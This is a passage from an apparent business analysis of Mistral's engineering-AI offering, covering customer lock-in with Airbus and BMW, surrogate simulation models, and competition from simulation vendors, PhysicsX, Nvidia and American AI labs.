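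The argument is that such customers are slow to leave. After two years, Mistral's engineers know which Airbus database contains the correct bolt settings, the agents connect to dozens of internal programs, and Airbus has tested a particular model on its documents. A rival with a 10% better model would have to repeat all this, and Airbus would probably not think it worth the trouble.

This is convincing for the engineers and connections, but less so for the data. Cleaning up the crash archive is probably the most expensive part of BMW's project. BMW owns the archive, so once it is clean, BMW can let any of Mistral's competitors train on it. In the published car tests, training the network cost only about $70. Mistral's work on the data could therefore make it easier for BMW to switch to another supplier.

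Mistral's promises also weaken the argument. It says its open-weight models ensure customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability", and its service package includes teaching the customer's staff to manage without Mistral. Nolan reported that more companies are designing their systems so they can swap models. This helped Mistral get in as a second supplier, but it also means customers who replace Claude with Large 4 can quickly switch back.

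Mistral will probably keep customers longest where changing the model means repeating a safety check. If Airbus ever certifies an onboard warning system that uses a Mistral network, it will keep that network for years. A customer could replace a search assistant for old reports without repeating such a check. So far, most of the work that Airbus and BMW have described in detail is closer to the search assistant.

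### Competitors

Mistral's rivals in late 2026 are simulation companies that already sell solvers to engineers, specialists that build surrogate models, and the American AI laboratories, which have stronger general models.

| Competitor | What it has that Mistral lacks | What Mistral has that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Design software, solvers and factory equipment | Its own family of large language models |
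| Synopsys, with Ansys | LS-DYNA, a widely used crash solver, and leading CFD software | Its own general models, and a base outside the United States |
| Dassault Systèmes | The CATIA design program, the Abaqus solver, and long relationships with manufacturers | Its own large language models and the clusters to train them |
| PhysicsX | Several more years of selling physics models to industry | Language models, data centres and much more money |
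| Nvidia | The chips, and free software for building surrogates | Engineers who work inside one customer's team for months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Stronger general models and far more revenue | Emmi's surrogate specialists, and a flagship model with open weights |

Simulation companies are probably Mistral's most dangerous rivals for the engineering work because they own the programs engineers use every day. Synopsys bought Ansys for about $35 billion in 2025 and acquired SimAI, a product that trains surrogates on a customer's past simulations. Siemens got a similar product, PhysicsAI, when it bought Altair. Engineers can use these products to train a surrogate on the results of a solver run without sending the files to another supplier, while Mistral has to persuade them to move data out of a competitor's program.

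These companies have a reason to hesitate to sell surrogates, because they earn money when customers run solvers and a good surrogate replaces some of those runs. Mistral has no solver sales to protect. But a solver company that refuses to sell surrogates will lose that business to someone else, and all three already use AI in their products.

Dassault Systèmes poses a particular problem for Mistral because it is French. Mistral can tell a defence customer that Ansys is American, but against Dassault it has to win on the quality of its AI. Airbus agreed in 2019 to adopt Dassault's 3DEXPERIENCE platform for designing and managing products, and BMW chose it in 2024. Dassault's cloud company, Outscale, has offered Mistral's models since 2024, and Dassault and Mistral could remain partners, with Mistral's agents operating Dassault's programs. Siemens is also both a competitor and a partner, since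 it joined Mistral and BMW in December's project on vehicle design and safety simulations.

PhysicsX, a London company founded in 2019, is the closest match for the team Mistral bought in Linz. It trains models on simulations for makers of aircraft, cars and machinery, and sends engineers to work with customers. It raised $135 million in June 2025 from investors including Siemens. General Catalyst has invested in both PhysicsX and Mistral. A customer that only wants a surrogate model for aerodynamics might prefer a specialist such as PhysicsX, while one that also wants help with manuals and code could get everything from Mistral.

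Nvidia works with Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault as well as Mistral, so it gains whichever of them wins. It invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025, and its PhysicsNeMo software is free. Mistral therefore gets little from its engineering collaboration with Nvidia that its competitors can't also get.

The American laboratories have concentrated more on office work and programming. In October, OpenAI extended its partnership with Atlassian, which makes planning software for teams, and Google had just presented Gemini 4 Argon with an emphasis on long professional tasks, FrenchWeb reported. Anthropic's agreement with Hitachi is closer to Mistral's business. It covers about 290,000 employees and includes work on energy, transport and industry. The Next Web named Google's partnership with Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, as the nearest American equivalent to Mistral's industrial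 package, though none of these deals is for predicting airflow or crashes.

Google could probably build such models. Its GraphCast model, published in 2023, was trained on decades of weather data and can forecast the next ten days in under a minute. Conventional forecasting programs do this by solving equations much like those for airflow around a car. Mistral's lead over Google in physics AI may therefore depend more on Google's choice of markets than on any secret technique.

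In June, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks, giving European manufacturers a reason to be wary of these suppliers. "It's been a validation of what we've been warning our customers about," Mensch told Nolan. A model on a customer's own computers would have kept working. Google offers Gemini on isolated machines in customers' buildings, so Mistral is no longer the only choice for a company that wants a well-known developer's model on-premises. But Google keeps control of the weights, while a customer with a copy of Large 4 can retrain it and keep using it under the terms of its licence.

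BMW could also do more of the work itself. It has the crash archive and plenty of computers, Nvidia's software is free, and the design of AB-UPT is public. But it would still need people who know both crash simulation and neural networks, and paying Mistral for some of its specialists' time may be easier than hiring them.
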